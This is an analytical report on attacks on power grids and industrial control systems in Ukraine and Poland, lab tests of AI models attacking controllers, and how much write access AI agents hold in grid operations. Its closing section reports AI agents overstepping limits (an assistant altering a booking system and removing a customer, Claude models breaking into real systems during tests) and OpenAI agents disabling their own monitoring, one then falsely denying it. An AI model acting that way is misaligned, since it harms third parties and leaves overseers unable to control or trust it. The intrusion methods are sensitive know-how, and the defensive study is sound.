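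Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the attack, and that it could have cut off two million people. An earlier CERT-UA report had said that the attackers temporarily switched off nine stations, but Zhora dismissed it as preliminary, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The Times of Israel reports that the malware disrupted one component of a power station's management systems. No public source documents customers losing power, but given these reports, it is safer to say that there was no confirmed outage than that the attack had no effect.

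The number of substations targeted is also uncertain. ESET found the network addresses of eight devices in its sample, and Idaho National Laboratory treats these as eight substations. There may have been fewer, because one substation can contain several addressable devices.

### What a simulated grid revealed

Most analysts had studied the two programs by reading their code. Salazar and colleagues wanted to run them, which requires a network that resembles a power company's. None of the nine existing test grids they examined supported more than two of the four protocols, so they built their own, with simulated RTUs, IEDs and breakers on an isolated network, and recorded what each module sent.

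They also tested the module that works inside substations on real devices. On an ABB IED in testing mode, the malware moved both the breaker and an isolator, a switch that separates equipment for maintenance. It had no physical effect on two Siemens devices. The team concludes that the attackers had tailored this module to ABB equipment. It is unclear why the malware worked in testing mode. The attackers may have tried the module only in a laboratory, or they may have known that the substation had left a device in that mode. Three commercial devices are a small sample, but simulated versions of them gave the same results.

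The original Industroyer was sloppily written. Its IEC 104 module ignored replies from the devices, including error messages, and skipped steps that a genuine control server would perform. Its success may have depended on how well the victim's equipment tolerated these errors. A monitor that checks whether traffic follows the protocol's rules would have detected it fairly easily.

Industroyer2 follows those rules. It also sends commands about a tenth as often as its predecessor, perhaps to avoid setting off alarms. Salazar and colleagues conclude that a defender would have to consider what the commands mean and ask, for example, whether there is a good reason to switch so many breakers at three substations at once. A rule that makes this judgement is harder to write than a protocol check, because operators sometimes isolate parts of the grid for maintenance.

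Salazar and colleagues' sample of Industroyer2 had 68 target points at three addresses, while ESET's sample had eight addresses. The attackers evidently prepared more than one copy, so the three substations that Salazar and colleagues infer were probably not the only targets.

The team used a separate model of a large North American regional grid to see how far an outage might spread. The model has more than 5,000 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The team assumed that an attacker had taken over the control room of one transmission company and could open its breakers.

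Tripping all of the company's devices does not necessarily black out the region. If the company's area loses about as much generation as demand, the rest of the grid can stay in balance and keep running. The wider grid was likely to survive when the company operated around 100 devices or fewer, but a complete collapse was the most likely result when it operated more than 200 and the attacker tripped all of them.

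These figures don't apply directly to Ukraine, because the team did not model its grid. The team also assumed that every command would work. SecurityWeek reports that the 2016 attackers targeted hundreds of control systems and compromised fewer than they intended. The more useful finding is that the number of devices a control room can reach limits the damage attackers can do from it. Salazar and colleagues suggest that companies assume attackers will take over a control room, and consider dividing substations among smaller control rooms with separate privileges.

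### The control server as the weapon, October 2022

On October 10, 2022, attackers caused an outage without bringing their own grid-specific malware. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) described the attack in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, written for Mandiant, the incident-response firm that investigated it, but did not name the victim.

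Investigators first saw the intruders in June 2022, on a server reachable from the internet, but how they got onto it is unknown. The intruders later reached a hypervisor from the office network. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine, and one of these was the control server for the victim's substations. The attackers used their control of the hypervisor to deliver files to that server, much as a technician might put a disc into a drive.

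The intruders may have had access to the control server for up to three months. Dragos calls the group ELECTRUM, and its *ELECTRUM Targeted Ukrainian Electric Entity Using Custom Tools and CaddyWiper Malware* dates the group's access to the hypervisor to June, which would make the period closer to four months. Proska and colleagues saw the intruders in the environment in June but date their access to the control server later.

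The server ran an outdated version of MicroSCADA, a control product that ABB used to sell and Hitachi Energy now owns. MicroSCADA includes a utility that runs programs written in the product's own programming language, and the attackers gave this utility a list of commands. The old version allowed such access by default. The manufacturer disabled it by default in a 2014 release, eight years before the attack.

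Proska and colleagues could not recover the commands. They think the commands were probably to open breakers, and that the control server would then have passed them to the substations' RTUs over IEC 104 or IEC 101, as it would an operator's commands. This inference is reasonable because the investigators know that the tool ran and that an unscheduled outage followed, but it doesn't establish which breakers the attackers addressed or whether they tried anything else.

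SC Media (2023), citing CyberScoop, reports that the 2022 outage lasted less than a day. No source gives the number of customers affected or the load lost. The outage came on the first day of a series of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. One of the attackers' files dates from September 23, so they may have been ready more than two weeks earlier and waited for the strikes. Proska and colleagues note the overlap but say they lack the evidence to connect the outage to the strikes.

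Two days later the attackers wiped computers in the victim's office network. They left the hypervisor and the control server alone, although wiping those would have hidden much more of the attack. The investigators suspect poor coordination between different teams of attackers.

The October 2022 attack lacked several clues that defenders had in the earlier ones. In 2015, dispatchers at two companies could see the cursor move. In 2016 and April 2022, a foreign program on the network sent commands that did not come from the control server. In October 2022, the commands came from the real control server, through one of its legitimate programs. Salazar and colleagues, whose paper had already been accepted when Mandiant published, added a note calling this a "paradigm shift." A device or network monitor that checks only whether a command comes from the control server would have let these commands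 through.

The October 2022 attack also took less work to develop. In 2017, ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could write and test Industroyer without access to the specialized equipment the target used. Proska and colleagues estimate that the attackers developed the control-system part of the October attack in as little as two months, and could do the same for other manufacturers' products. The estimate is based on file dates and doesn't account for what the group had already learned from seven years of attacking Ukraine's grid.

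### The four attacks side by side

| | December 2015 | December 2016 | April 2022 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | Probably phishing, then stolen logins over VPNs | Probably phishing, then reused logins and a machine reachable from the office network | Unknown; in the office network by February 17 | An internet-facing server, then the hypervisor that ran the control server |
| **Last program before the device** | The companies' own control software, which people operated remotely | Industroyer | Industroyer2 | MicroSCADA, through its native tool |
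| **Device reached** | Substation breakers; serial-to-Ethernet converters | Breakers at one transmission substation; four relays targeted without success | Up to eight devices targeted; none confirmed to have obeyed | Probably breakers, through the substations' RTUs |
| **Effect** | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours; converters destroyed | About 203 megawatts lost; power fully back in an hour and 15 minutes | No confirmed outage | An outage of less than a day, size unpublished |
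| **Still unknown** | Where the logins came from; how the attackers loaded the firmware | The exact crossing into the control network; which commands Industroyer sent; the purpose of the relay attempt | The entry; the crossing into the control network; whether any station was briefly disconnected | The first point of entry; the commands |

No published account of these attacks shows anyone using engineering software to change a substation device. The attackers used operating software, or malware that imitates it, to operate breakers. Idaho National Laboratory writes that the 2015 attackers used the "engineered functionality" of the control platforms, but this phrase refers to functions that the designers had built in, such as opening a breaker, and not to engineering software.

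Two episodes come close to being attacks through engineering tools. Corrupting the converters' firmware in 2015 was clearly an engineering change, but investigators never learned which program delivered it. The attackers may have used the manufacturer's tool or reached the same update function another way. The MicroSCADA utility used in October 2022 is a borderline case. It runs programs in a language that engineers use to build control functions, so it can do more than an operator's screen can. But it is part of the control server, and it probably sent the same breaker command that an operator might have sent.

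In 2016 the attackers also damaged engineering data. Salazar and colleagues found that Industroyer's wiper deletes the files that describe a substation's devices and how they work together, which makes quick remote recovery much harder. Deleting these files doesn't require the software that creates them.

The attackers clearly had engineering knowledge. Salazar and colleagues infer from fixed values in Industroyer's code that its developers had recordings of traffic from working substations. An engineering workstation would have been another good source, and the attackers may well have looked at one. They wiped computers and switched off logs, and investigators failed to recover several of their scripts, so the missing evidence could include engineering software. The public record includes several cases of attackers sending breaker commands and one case of attackers replacing firmware, but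 no confirmed case of attackers changing a relay's settings or a device's control logic.

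## Have the same access paths been closed since?

On December 29, 2025, ten years and six days after the first Ukrainian blackout, attackers got into at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland through remote connections that required no more than a username and password. The same day, during snowstorms and low temperatures, they also attacked a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe the leftover heat to homes. They damaged equipment at every farm they entered, but no public source reports that customers lost power or heat. They got in largely by methods already used against Ukrainian utilities.

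### Default passwords at the wind and solar farms

Most of the public detail comes from the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, released in January 2026 by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams. Each farm connects to the grid through a small, normally unstaffed substation. The local distribution company monitors and controls the substation through an RTU, while maintenance staff reach it through a device that serves as both VPN and firewall. At every farm the attackers entered, the VPN was reachable from the internet and did not require multi-factor login (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). The Ukrainian companies' VPNs also lacked multi-factor login in 2015.

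Nobody knows exactly how the attackers got past the VPNs, because they reset the devices and erased the logs. CERT Polska has two possible explanations. For long periods, some of the devices had flaws that let an outsider run code on them. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given access to many farms. Many farms had divided their networks into segments, which should have contained an intruder, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that controlled access to the segments.

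Once inside, the attackers logged in to most of the equipment with default passwords, and then damaged it.

| Equipment | What the attackers did | Closest Ukrainian precedent |
|---|---|---|
| RTUs from Hitachi | Loaded corrupted firmware, which made the units restart endlessly | Corrupted converter firmware, 2015 |
| RTUs from Mikronika, a Polish manufacturer | Deleted the files on them | Destruction of an operator panel inside an RTU, 2015 |
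| Protective relays, in two cases | Deleted files the relay needs, so that it shut down and could not restart | The failed attempt on four relays, 2016 |
| Serial-to-Ethernet converters | Reset them, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses | Permanent destruction of converters, 2015 |
| Operator-screen computers, at some farms | Wiped them | KillDisk, 2015 |

The attacks on relays show the clearest escalation. The 2016 attempt failed, but in Poland the attackers needed only a built-in account with a default password. They disabled the relays but, as far as anyone has reported, did not change their settings. Staff would notice a disabled relay much sooner than a wrong threshold. The converters were damaged less than in 2015, because their firmware was intact and a technician on site can probably reconfigure them.

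Defenses against some of these methods existed, but the owners had not turned them on. Newer versions of the Hitachi RTU can reject firmware that lacks a valid digital signature, but the owner has to activate the check, and none of the affected sites had done so. Even with the check on, attackers might have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version. The relay account would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

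At some farms, the operator-screen computer had a different administrator password from the usual one. The attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. This is unusually close to a controlled comparison for an incident, and it suggests that changing the default passwords would have prevented much of the damage.

With the RTUs down, the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska judges that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Even losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time. The investigators describe no breaker commands at the farms, and it isn't clear why the attackers didn't try any.

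At least part of the destruction was automated. The attackers' software worked through the devices in order of network address, and if it failed on one device, it did not go on to the rest of that network segment.

The larger of the two heat and power plants supplies nearly half a million customers. The attackers used VPN accounts without multi-factor login there too. Signs of an intruder dated back to March 2025, though the investigators could not fully confirm that the spring and winter intruders were the same. Security software blocked the program meant to wipe the plant's computers.

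We can't estimate how common these weaknesses are from a list of victims, because companies that had fixed them are less likely to be on it. But dozens of sites in an EU country bordering Ukraine still had them after a decade of warnings. Wind and solar farms are small and numerous, and contractors often set them up, so they may be worse protected than the large substations people usually think of when they discuss grid security.

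### The private mobile network

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August 2026, describes what happened at the other heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The analysis took more than three months. At about 7 a.m. the plant's steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information, but CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks that day.

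Investigators traced the attack to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that controls equipment such as pumps and turbines. The PLC had a built-in mobile modem and communicated with the local distribution company over a private mobile network. On such a network, the mobile operator carries traffic for one customer's SIM cards separately from the internet, so someone scanning the internet will not find the connected devices. The investigators ruled out that this controller had been exposed to the internet by accident.

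From the internet, the attackers got past a wind farm's VPN and logged in to its mobile router, which had a SIM card for the distribution company's private mobile network. On December 18 they began searching that network for other devices and found the heating plant's controller. It still had its default administrator password and was also connected to the plant's own control network.

To make its network harder to attack from wind farms, the distribution company required its traffic with a farm's RTU to pass over a serial link. The wind farm met this requirement, but the company had set no rules for the router's administration interface, which was connected to the farm's firewall device. The installer had changed the router's default password, and it is not known how the attackers got the new one.

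Outsiders could not reach the private network directly from the internet, but its configuration let any device on it connect to any other. The safety of a heating plant therefore came to depend on a wind farm's VPN, which the plant did not control. Operators who believe that only trusted devices share their network have less reason to change default passwords, and each operator on this network may have assumed that the others' devices could be trusted.

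CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. Its survey of other organizations found that the open configuration was common in Poland, and it believes similar ones are widespread abroad. Utilities also send breaker commands over leased private networks, so this matters well beyond heating plants. CERT Polska recommends that network owners block connections between member devices. It also advises plants that can't check how such a network is set up to trust it no more than the internet.

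The attackers spent a week exploring the plant's network before they acted. According to staff, they then stopped several Siemens controllers and set a password that blocked changes. The operators kept the outage short by resetting the controllers and reloading the control logic from backups, but the reset also erased the logs. Recovery began at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. They could have interfered again, and the plant's staff had no reason to expect it because they thought they were correcting a contractor's mistake.

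### Who was responsible

CERT Polska connects the attacks to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that analysts link this group to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. ESET and Dragos instead attributed the attacks, each with moderate confidence, to Sandworm, the military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* lists both attributions without choosing between them.

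The two sides relied on different evidence. CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers the attackers used largely overlapped with those Cisco and the FBI had attributed to Static Tundra. ESET's *Russian Sandworm group attacks energy company in Poland with DynoWiper* (2026) argues that the wiping program and the methods closely resemble an earlier Sandworm attack in Ukraine. CERT Polska made a similar comparison and saw some likeness, but thought it too general to establish whether Sandworm had taken part at all.

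Both attributions could be partly right if one group opened the networks and another supplied the wiper, but nobody has published evidence of this. CERT Polska's case seems somewhat stronger on how the attackers got in, because it covers several victims and does not depend on one program. If CERT Polska is right, this was the group's first publicly known destructive attack, and a second Russian service has taken up the kind of attacks Sandworm had been carrying out in Ukraine. A utility would need to fix the same weaknesses whichever group was responsible.

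### Has AI made these attacks cheaper?

CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of the wiping script that the attackers ran at the manufacturing company in Poland. The script contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and its method of overwriting files looks faster than the obvious one but is much slower. The code was mediocre, but using AI saved the attackers some work and helped hide who they were, because the script had too few distinctive features for investigators to use it for attribution.

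In August 2026, five US agencies warned of a more direct use of AI against industrial equipment. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of controllers. The scripts use public information about known weaknesses, are disguised as monitoring tools, and can read and change a controller's memory, settings and control logic. The agencies believe the attackers are still exploring targets and testing their tools, and describe no physical damage from this activity.

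The agencies write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, but they give no measurements. The controllers most at risk are reachable from the internet and have default or minimal passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) quotes Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, who agrees that AI makes the problem more urgent but thinks the main lesson is still to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. OPSWAT sells security products, but the Polish evidence supports his view.

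Inexperienced attackers have also used AI to look for a way into OT. In May 2026 Dragos described an intrusion into several Mexican government organizations in which commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, mapped the networks and identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route. The attackers did not reach the control systems. They had no earlier experience with OT, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so without AI they might not have known which machine to try.

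Laboratory tests give a better idea of how far current models can get. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test that Booz Allen Hamilton ran at its Virginia laboratory. The company built an isolated imitation factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a control server and a robotic arm. It told the models how the network was divided, but gave them no engineering documents or OT guidance. The models achieved all eight attack goals, and in one run a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The rules required a person to approve any physical action.

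The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so Booz Allen's test measured how quickly AI can exploit weaknesses like those in Poland. Firewalls and other defenses slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. Pogorelec concludes that a skilled engineer could have made the same moves, and that AI mainly sped up work that used to take several specialists days.

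Booz Allen has a commercial interest in such a result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems. CyberScoop points out that the company also sells AI security tools, but that the main conclusions of another Booz Allen report on AI and cyberattacks agreed with those of independent experts. Booz Allen also set the eight goals itself. The test is good evidence that a model can get through a poorly protected plant in minutes, but weaker evidence about how often a model would succeed at a typical plant.

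### Accepted writes and lasting effects

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), from universities in China and Britain, ran a more systematic test. They connected four commercial controllers from different manufacturers to simulations of four physical processes, such as keeping a tank at the right level or a heater at the right temperature. They gave five AI models network access to the controller and a harmful goal for each process, but did not tell them which protocol the controller used or which of its values mattered. Each model made three attempts at every combination of controller and process, for 240 runs in total. Each attempt was limited to 100 actions and an hour.

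The researchers wanted to distinguish writes that a controller accepts from writes that have a lasting physical effect. A controller may accept a new value that has no role in the process. If the value matters, the control program may overwrite it a moment later, or its protective logic may push the process back toward safety. The researchers therefore used network recordings and the simulated process to determine how far each run got, and ignored the models' own reports of their results.

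| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Had a write accepted | 141 |
| Wrote to a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept the process in the target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Of the 141 runs with an accepted write, 66 never achieved the lasting effect. Counting every accepted write as a success would have almost doubled the apparent success rate. The hardest process had four connected tanks, and the attacker had to overfill one while keeping another within a narrow range. Only 11 of the 33 runs that wrote to a relevant value in that process succeeded.

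Many runs failed earlier, because the model could not work out how to communicate with the controller. In all 60 runs against the Beckhoff controller, for example, the model found the controller's service, but it got valid data in only 12. Zhou and colleagues warn against relying on this difficulty for protection. When they put all four processes behind one common protocol on a software controller, the model got as far as writing to a relevant value in every run. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15. Once a model could read data, it could nearly always write too, partly because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable.

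The 31 percent success rate does not carry over directly to a substation. The test used one controller at a time, simulated equipment and no operators to intervene, and each model started with network access that real attackers must first gain. The processes tested also differ from switching a breaker. A tank's controller keeps trying to restore the level, so an attacker has to keep overcoming it, whereas an open breaker normally stays open until someone closes it. An accepted command to a breaker is therefore much more likely to have a lasting effect. The surrounding grid may still absorb the loss, as Poland's would have done if all the farms had stopped.

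Zhou and colleagues also tested whether better information helps an attacker. In 90 matched pairs of runs, they gave the models a more detailed view of the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loop. The number of runs that achieved the lasting effect rose from 38 to 57, although the models were no better at finding or reading the controller. They recommend that access to detailed monitoring data should not automatically include permission to write. That separation is harder to keep when a utility deploys its own AI agent, because the agent needs both to run equipment well.

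## What write access do AI agents hold in control systems today?

Utilities and manufacturers use language-model agents mostly to read documents, run studies and draft changes for engineers to approve. As of late 2026, the public record contains no confirmed case of such an agent sending commands to live substation equipment. The closest case is a pilot in eastern China, where an AI system halted hydropower units and reconfigured five power lines, but nothing published suggests that it runs on a language model. The evidence is thin, and actual deployments may go further than the published ones, because utilities have good reasons not to publish how their control rooms work.

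An agent's power over equipment depends partly on what it can change, from opening a breaker to replacing firmware, and partly on whether a person must approve each change. Some agents only advise. Their accounts can't change anything, so a person who accepts a suggestion has to enter the command separately. Others prepare changes that software holds until a person approves them. An agent can also make changes without anyone's approval.

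Unlike an agent that only gives advice, an agent that needs approval already has a tool that can write to the control system. If the approval software fails, or the person approves a change without reading it, the change goes through.

### Advice in grid control rooms

The best-documented agents at a grid operator belong to the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Each day, equipment owners send it more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 engineering conference panel. One of CAISO's agents writes a nightly report that flags anomalies in the next day's outages. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical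 outages and raises alerts. The nightly analysis covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, but human reviewers make the decisions.

Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, and the account is partly an advertisement. It gives no figures for how often reviewers reject the agents' findings or how often the agents miss a problem, which would be more informative than the speed. The reviewers decide which lines and generators may go out of service and when, so an agent with no write access could still contribute to a bad switching decision if reviewers came to accept its reports without much checking.

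PJM, which operates the transmission grid in much of the eastern United States, uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants. Its chief strategy officer rules out going much further for now: "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Khuhro reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, envisions AI also helping with switching and dispatch, but with a human in the loop and manual control preserved. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time.

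Utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that results that are uneven or can't be audited are holding back wider use.

### Agents that write controller code

Commercial agents get their deepest write access through engineering software rather than operating software. Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent for factory automation in April 2026. According to Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering*, the agent writes and tests programs for industrial controllers, builds operator screens, and configures motor drives and network connections from a spreadsheet. In November 2026 Siemens extended it to PCS 7, a control system for chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. In PCS 7, the agent turns lists of sensors, valves and pumps into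 control modules and fills in details such as alarm limits.

The agent thus drafts both settings and control logic, and firmware is the only layer below them. Siemens says the PCS 7 version works in an engineering environment separate from the running plant, and that engineers decide what moves to production through their usual testing and approval procedures. This separates the agent from the equipment more than an approval button would.

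The arrangement still depends on engineers noticing mistakes in control logic. The agent checks its own work before an engineer sees it. This should remove simple errors but may make reviewers less suspicious of what remains. Siemens advertises work two to five times faster than by hand. If engineers accept more drafts per day, they probably give each one less attention.

Adoption is growing, according to Siemens, the only source for these numbers. More than 100 companies use the agent, which Siemens offers to more than 600,000 users of its factory engineering software. Paid licenses more than tripled between July and October 2026. The chemical company BASF is among the first to test the PCS 7 version. These products are for factories and process plants, not substation relays.

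### Connectors to industrial protocols

An agent that operates equipment needs a connector to translate its tool calls into messages that a controller accepts. Developers often build connectors on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs list tools for agents to call. A connector can also link an agent to software instead of equipment. According to Khuhro, agents at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory use MCP to run grid simulations.

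Some research projects connect language models to machines. They often use OPC UA, an industrial communication standard that presents a machine's data and functions in an organized structure. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) uses OPC UA to let people operate machines with ordinary language instead of touch-screen menus. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), agents call the functions of factory machines through MCP tools.

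*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents prototype MCP connectors for ten industrial protocols and evaluates three of them: the messaging standard MQTT, OPC UA, and Modbus, a simple protocol that many controllers support. The seven unevaluated protocols include DNP3, which many North American utilities use to communicate with substations. The DNP3 module has functions for reading and controlling numbered points, which in a substation can include breakers. The set doesn't include IEC 101, IEC 104 or IEC 61850, which Industroyer used in Ukraine.

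The team ran 870 trials on simulated devices. All 480 trials under normal conditions succeeded, and the connectors returned a clear error in all 210 trials with a deliberate fault. To make the results repeatable, the researchers replayed fixed sequences of tool calls instead of having a language model choose the actions. The trials are therefore good evidence that the connectors work, but they don't show how an agent would use them.

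An owner can turn off writing in a connector's configuration. When writing is on, the Modbus connector rejects any value outside 0 to 65,535, the range the protocol's number format can hold. It does not check whether a value within that range is safe. If a tank overflows at a setting of 900, the connector will still pass on 1,000.

The agent uses the same tools whether a connector leads to a simulated device or to real equipment. Engineers can therefore test an agent before connecting it to a plant, but a configuration mistake could send the test's writes to real equipment. Xavier and colleagues don't claim that anyone has used the connectors in production.

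### Research agents for the power grid

Researchers have built many language-model agents for grid operation, nearly all of which work with simulations. NREL, a US national laboratory, called one of its early reports the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in a grid control room. *TwinGridShield* (2026) lists tasks an agent might do there, such as summarizing alarms, working out how to shift generation between plants, or preparing a request to switch equipment.

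The agents usually leave the calculations to conventional software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares them by the simulation program each uses. Grid-Agent, for example, looks for places where a grid exceeds its limits and proposes corrections, which a second agent tests in a simulation. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies whether the grid can accommodate a new connection. Its designers intend it to pass a case to a person if the calculation fails or information is missing. It chose the right tool 84 percent of the time on 50 test cases, which is adequate for a study an engineer will review but poor for operating breakers.

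*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests an agent that needs approval for some of its actions. The agent answers operators' questions using a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a computer model that takes in measurements from the real grid. The language model can produce only a tool request or a final answer. Separate software checks each request against a list of permitted tools and limits the number of steps. It also holds any action with side effects, such as changing the system's state or sending a notification, until an operator approves. Each approval works once, for one user, session, tool and set of inputs, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless action and use it for another.

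The researchers ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, for 1,416 runs, and found no rule violations. In a separate set of 590 runs, their main model completed the task 93.7 percent of the time, and none of its mistakes got past the limits.

When the researchers then removed the checking software, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that should have required it. This is partly a result of the setup, because removing the software also removed the step for requesting an operator's approval. But it does confirm that the restraint came from the software and not the model. The rules ensure that an operator has approved an action, but the operator can still approve a bad one.

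Mylonas and colleagues also compared seven earlier grid assistants and found none whose publication described mandatory human approval for any type of action. They caution that a publication may omit a safeguard the system has. Most of these assistants could not have affected a real grid, so their developers had little reason to add an approval step.

According to *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), the US Department of Energy has released a testbed for evaluating AI agents in operational technology. The testbed may lead to better tests.

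### Learning controllers that act alone

Machine-learning controllers are older than language-model agents, and some have run industrial processes such as cooling within fixed limits. A typical controller takes measurements as input and outputs a number or one of a few set actions. It does not read text, so prompt injection can't redirect it. According to guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models, for example to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

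The Chinese pilot seems to belong to this group. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a dispatch agent in Xinchang County that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions score best. On June 12, 2026, a surge in solar output reversed the flow of power. The agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines. Changing a line's operating mode probably means opening and closing switches, which would be the shallowest kind of write access, although the grid was live.

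Xinhua, a state news agency, doesn't say whether a dispatcher confirmed the commands or what limits apply to the agent. Its report that the agent responded "instantly" and made the line changes "automatically" suggests that nobody approved them, but a short news item about a state company's success is weak evidence of that.

### An agent that can reboot a live process

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) gives a much fuller account of an agent that acts alone. Le and Stadler used reinforcement learning to train the agent to defend an imitation industrial network against intruders. The network has two computers with operator screens, an engineering workstation, and two controllers that each run a water tank. The intruder starts in the office network and tries to disrupt the tanks.

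The agent receives only six numbers, each a count of the data packets that crossed some part of the network during a 30-second period, so it can't see the intruder directly. One covers traffic between the network's segments, three cover traffic between the office network and each of the three computers, and two cover traffic to and from the controllers. Normal operation also produces traffic, so a high count may not indicate an intruder.

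The best version of the agent in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) interprets the counts by keeping 500 guesses about the state of the network. Each guess covers how far the intruder has got on each computer and whether either tank has been disrupted. The agent updates how likely each guess is as new counts arrive.

The agent then chooses one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything at once. A reset reboots the machine, renews its login credentials and changes its network address. This can remove an intruder, but it can also interrupt the process.

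Le and Stadler assigned a penalty to each stage of intrusion, to a disrupted tank and to the agent's own actions. During training, the agent learned to minimize the expected total penalty. A disrupted tank has a high penalty, so the agent will make some unnecessary resets to avoid one.

The only firm limit on this agent is its list of seven actions, none of which can change a setpoint or load new control logic. The penalty for a reset discourages the agent from overusing resets but doesn't prevent them. No person approves a reset, and no separate check confirms that the process can safely stop at that moment. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety. In a substation, a comparable agent might restart a protective relay while its line was carrying current, leaving the line without that relay's protection until the restart finished.

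In the imitation network, the agent did almost as well against three types of attack as a version that could see the intruder's progress directly. Pogorelec points out that the agent's guesses rely on a built-in model of how the attacker behaves. A real defender would not have an accurate one. The researchers also had only 40,000 measurement periods of data, while a full model of the traffic needs about 100 million. They did not test other networks or other types of attack, so the agent is far from ready for use in a plant. Their next step is a trial on an industrial testbed.

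Apart from the Chinese pilot, the systems with the most freedom to act are the ones furthest from real equipment:

| System | Status in late 2026 | Deepest change it can make | Who releases the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO's outage agents | In production | None | Advice only |
| Siemens' engineering agent | Commercial product | Control logic | Engineers, before it reaches the plant |
| IndustriConnect | Prototype on simulated devices | Values in a controller | Depends on how the owner sets up the agent |
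| Mylonas and colleagues' grid assistant | Research on a digital twin | Actions with side effects | An operator approves each one |
| State Grid Zhejiang's dispatch agent | Pilot on a live grid | Halting generators and reconfiguring lines | Unclear; possibly the agent alone |
| Le and Stadler's intrusion-response agent | Research on an imitation network | Resetting computers and processes | The agent alone |

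### What agents have done without an attacker

Agents sometimes exceed their instructions even when nobody is manipulating them. The published cases involve the kind of language-model agent that a utility might deploy, though none occurred in a substation.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, discusses an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. ASD calls this specification gaming, which is when an agent achieves its stated goal in a way its user did not intend. A grid agent told to clear an alarm could similarly raise the threshold that triggers it, which would make the screen look normal.

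*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had permission to attack only simulated systems. Testers had told them that the environment was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal what they did. A utility that tests its agent on a digital twin of the grid would face a similar risk if someone mistakenly connected the agent's tools to the actual grid.

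In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

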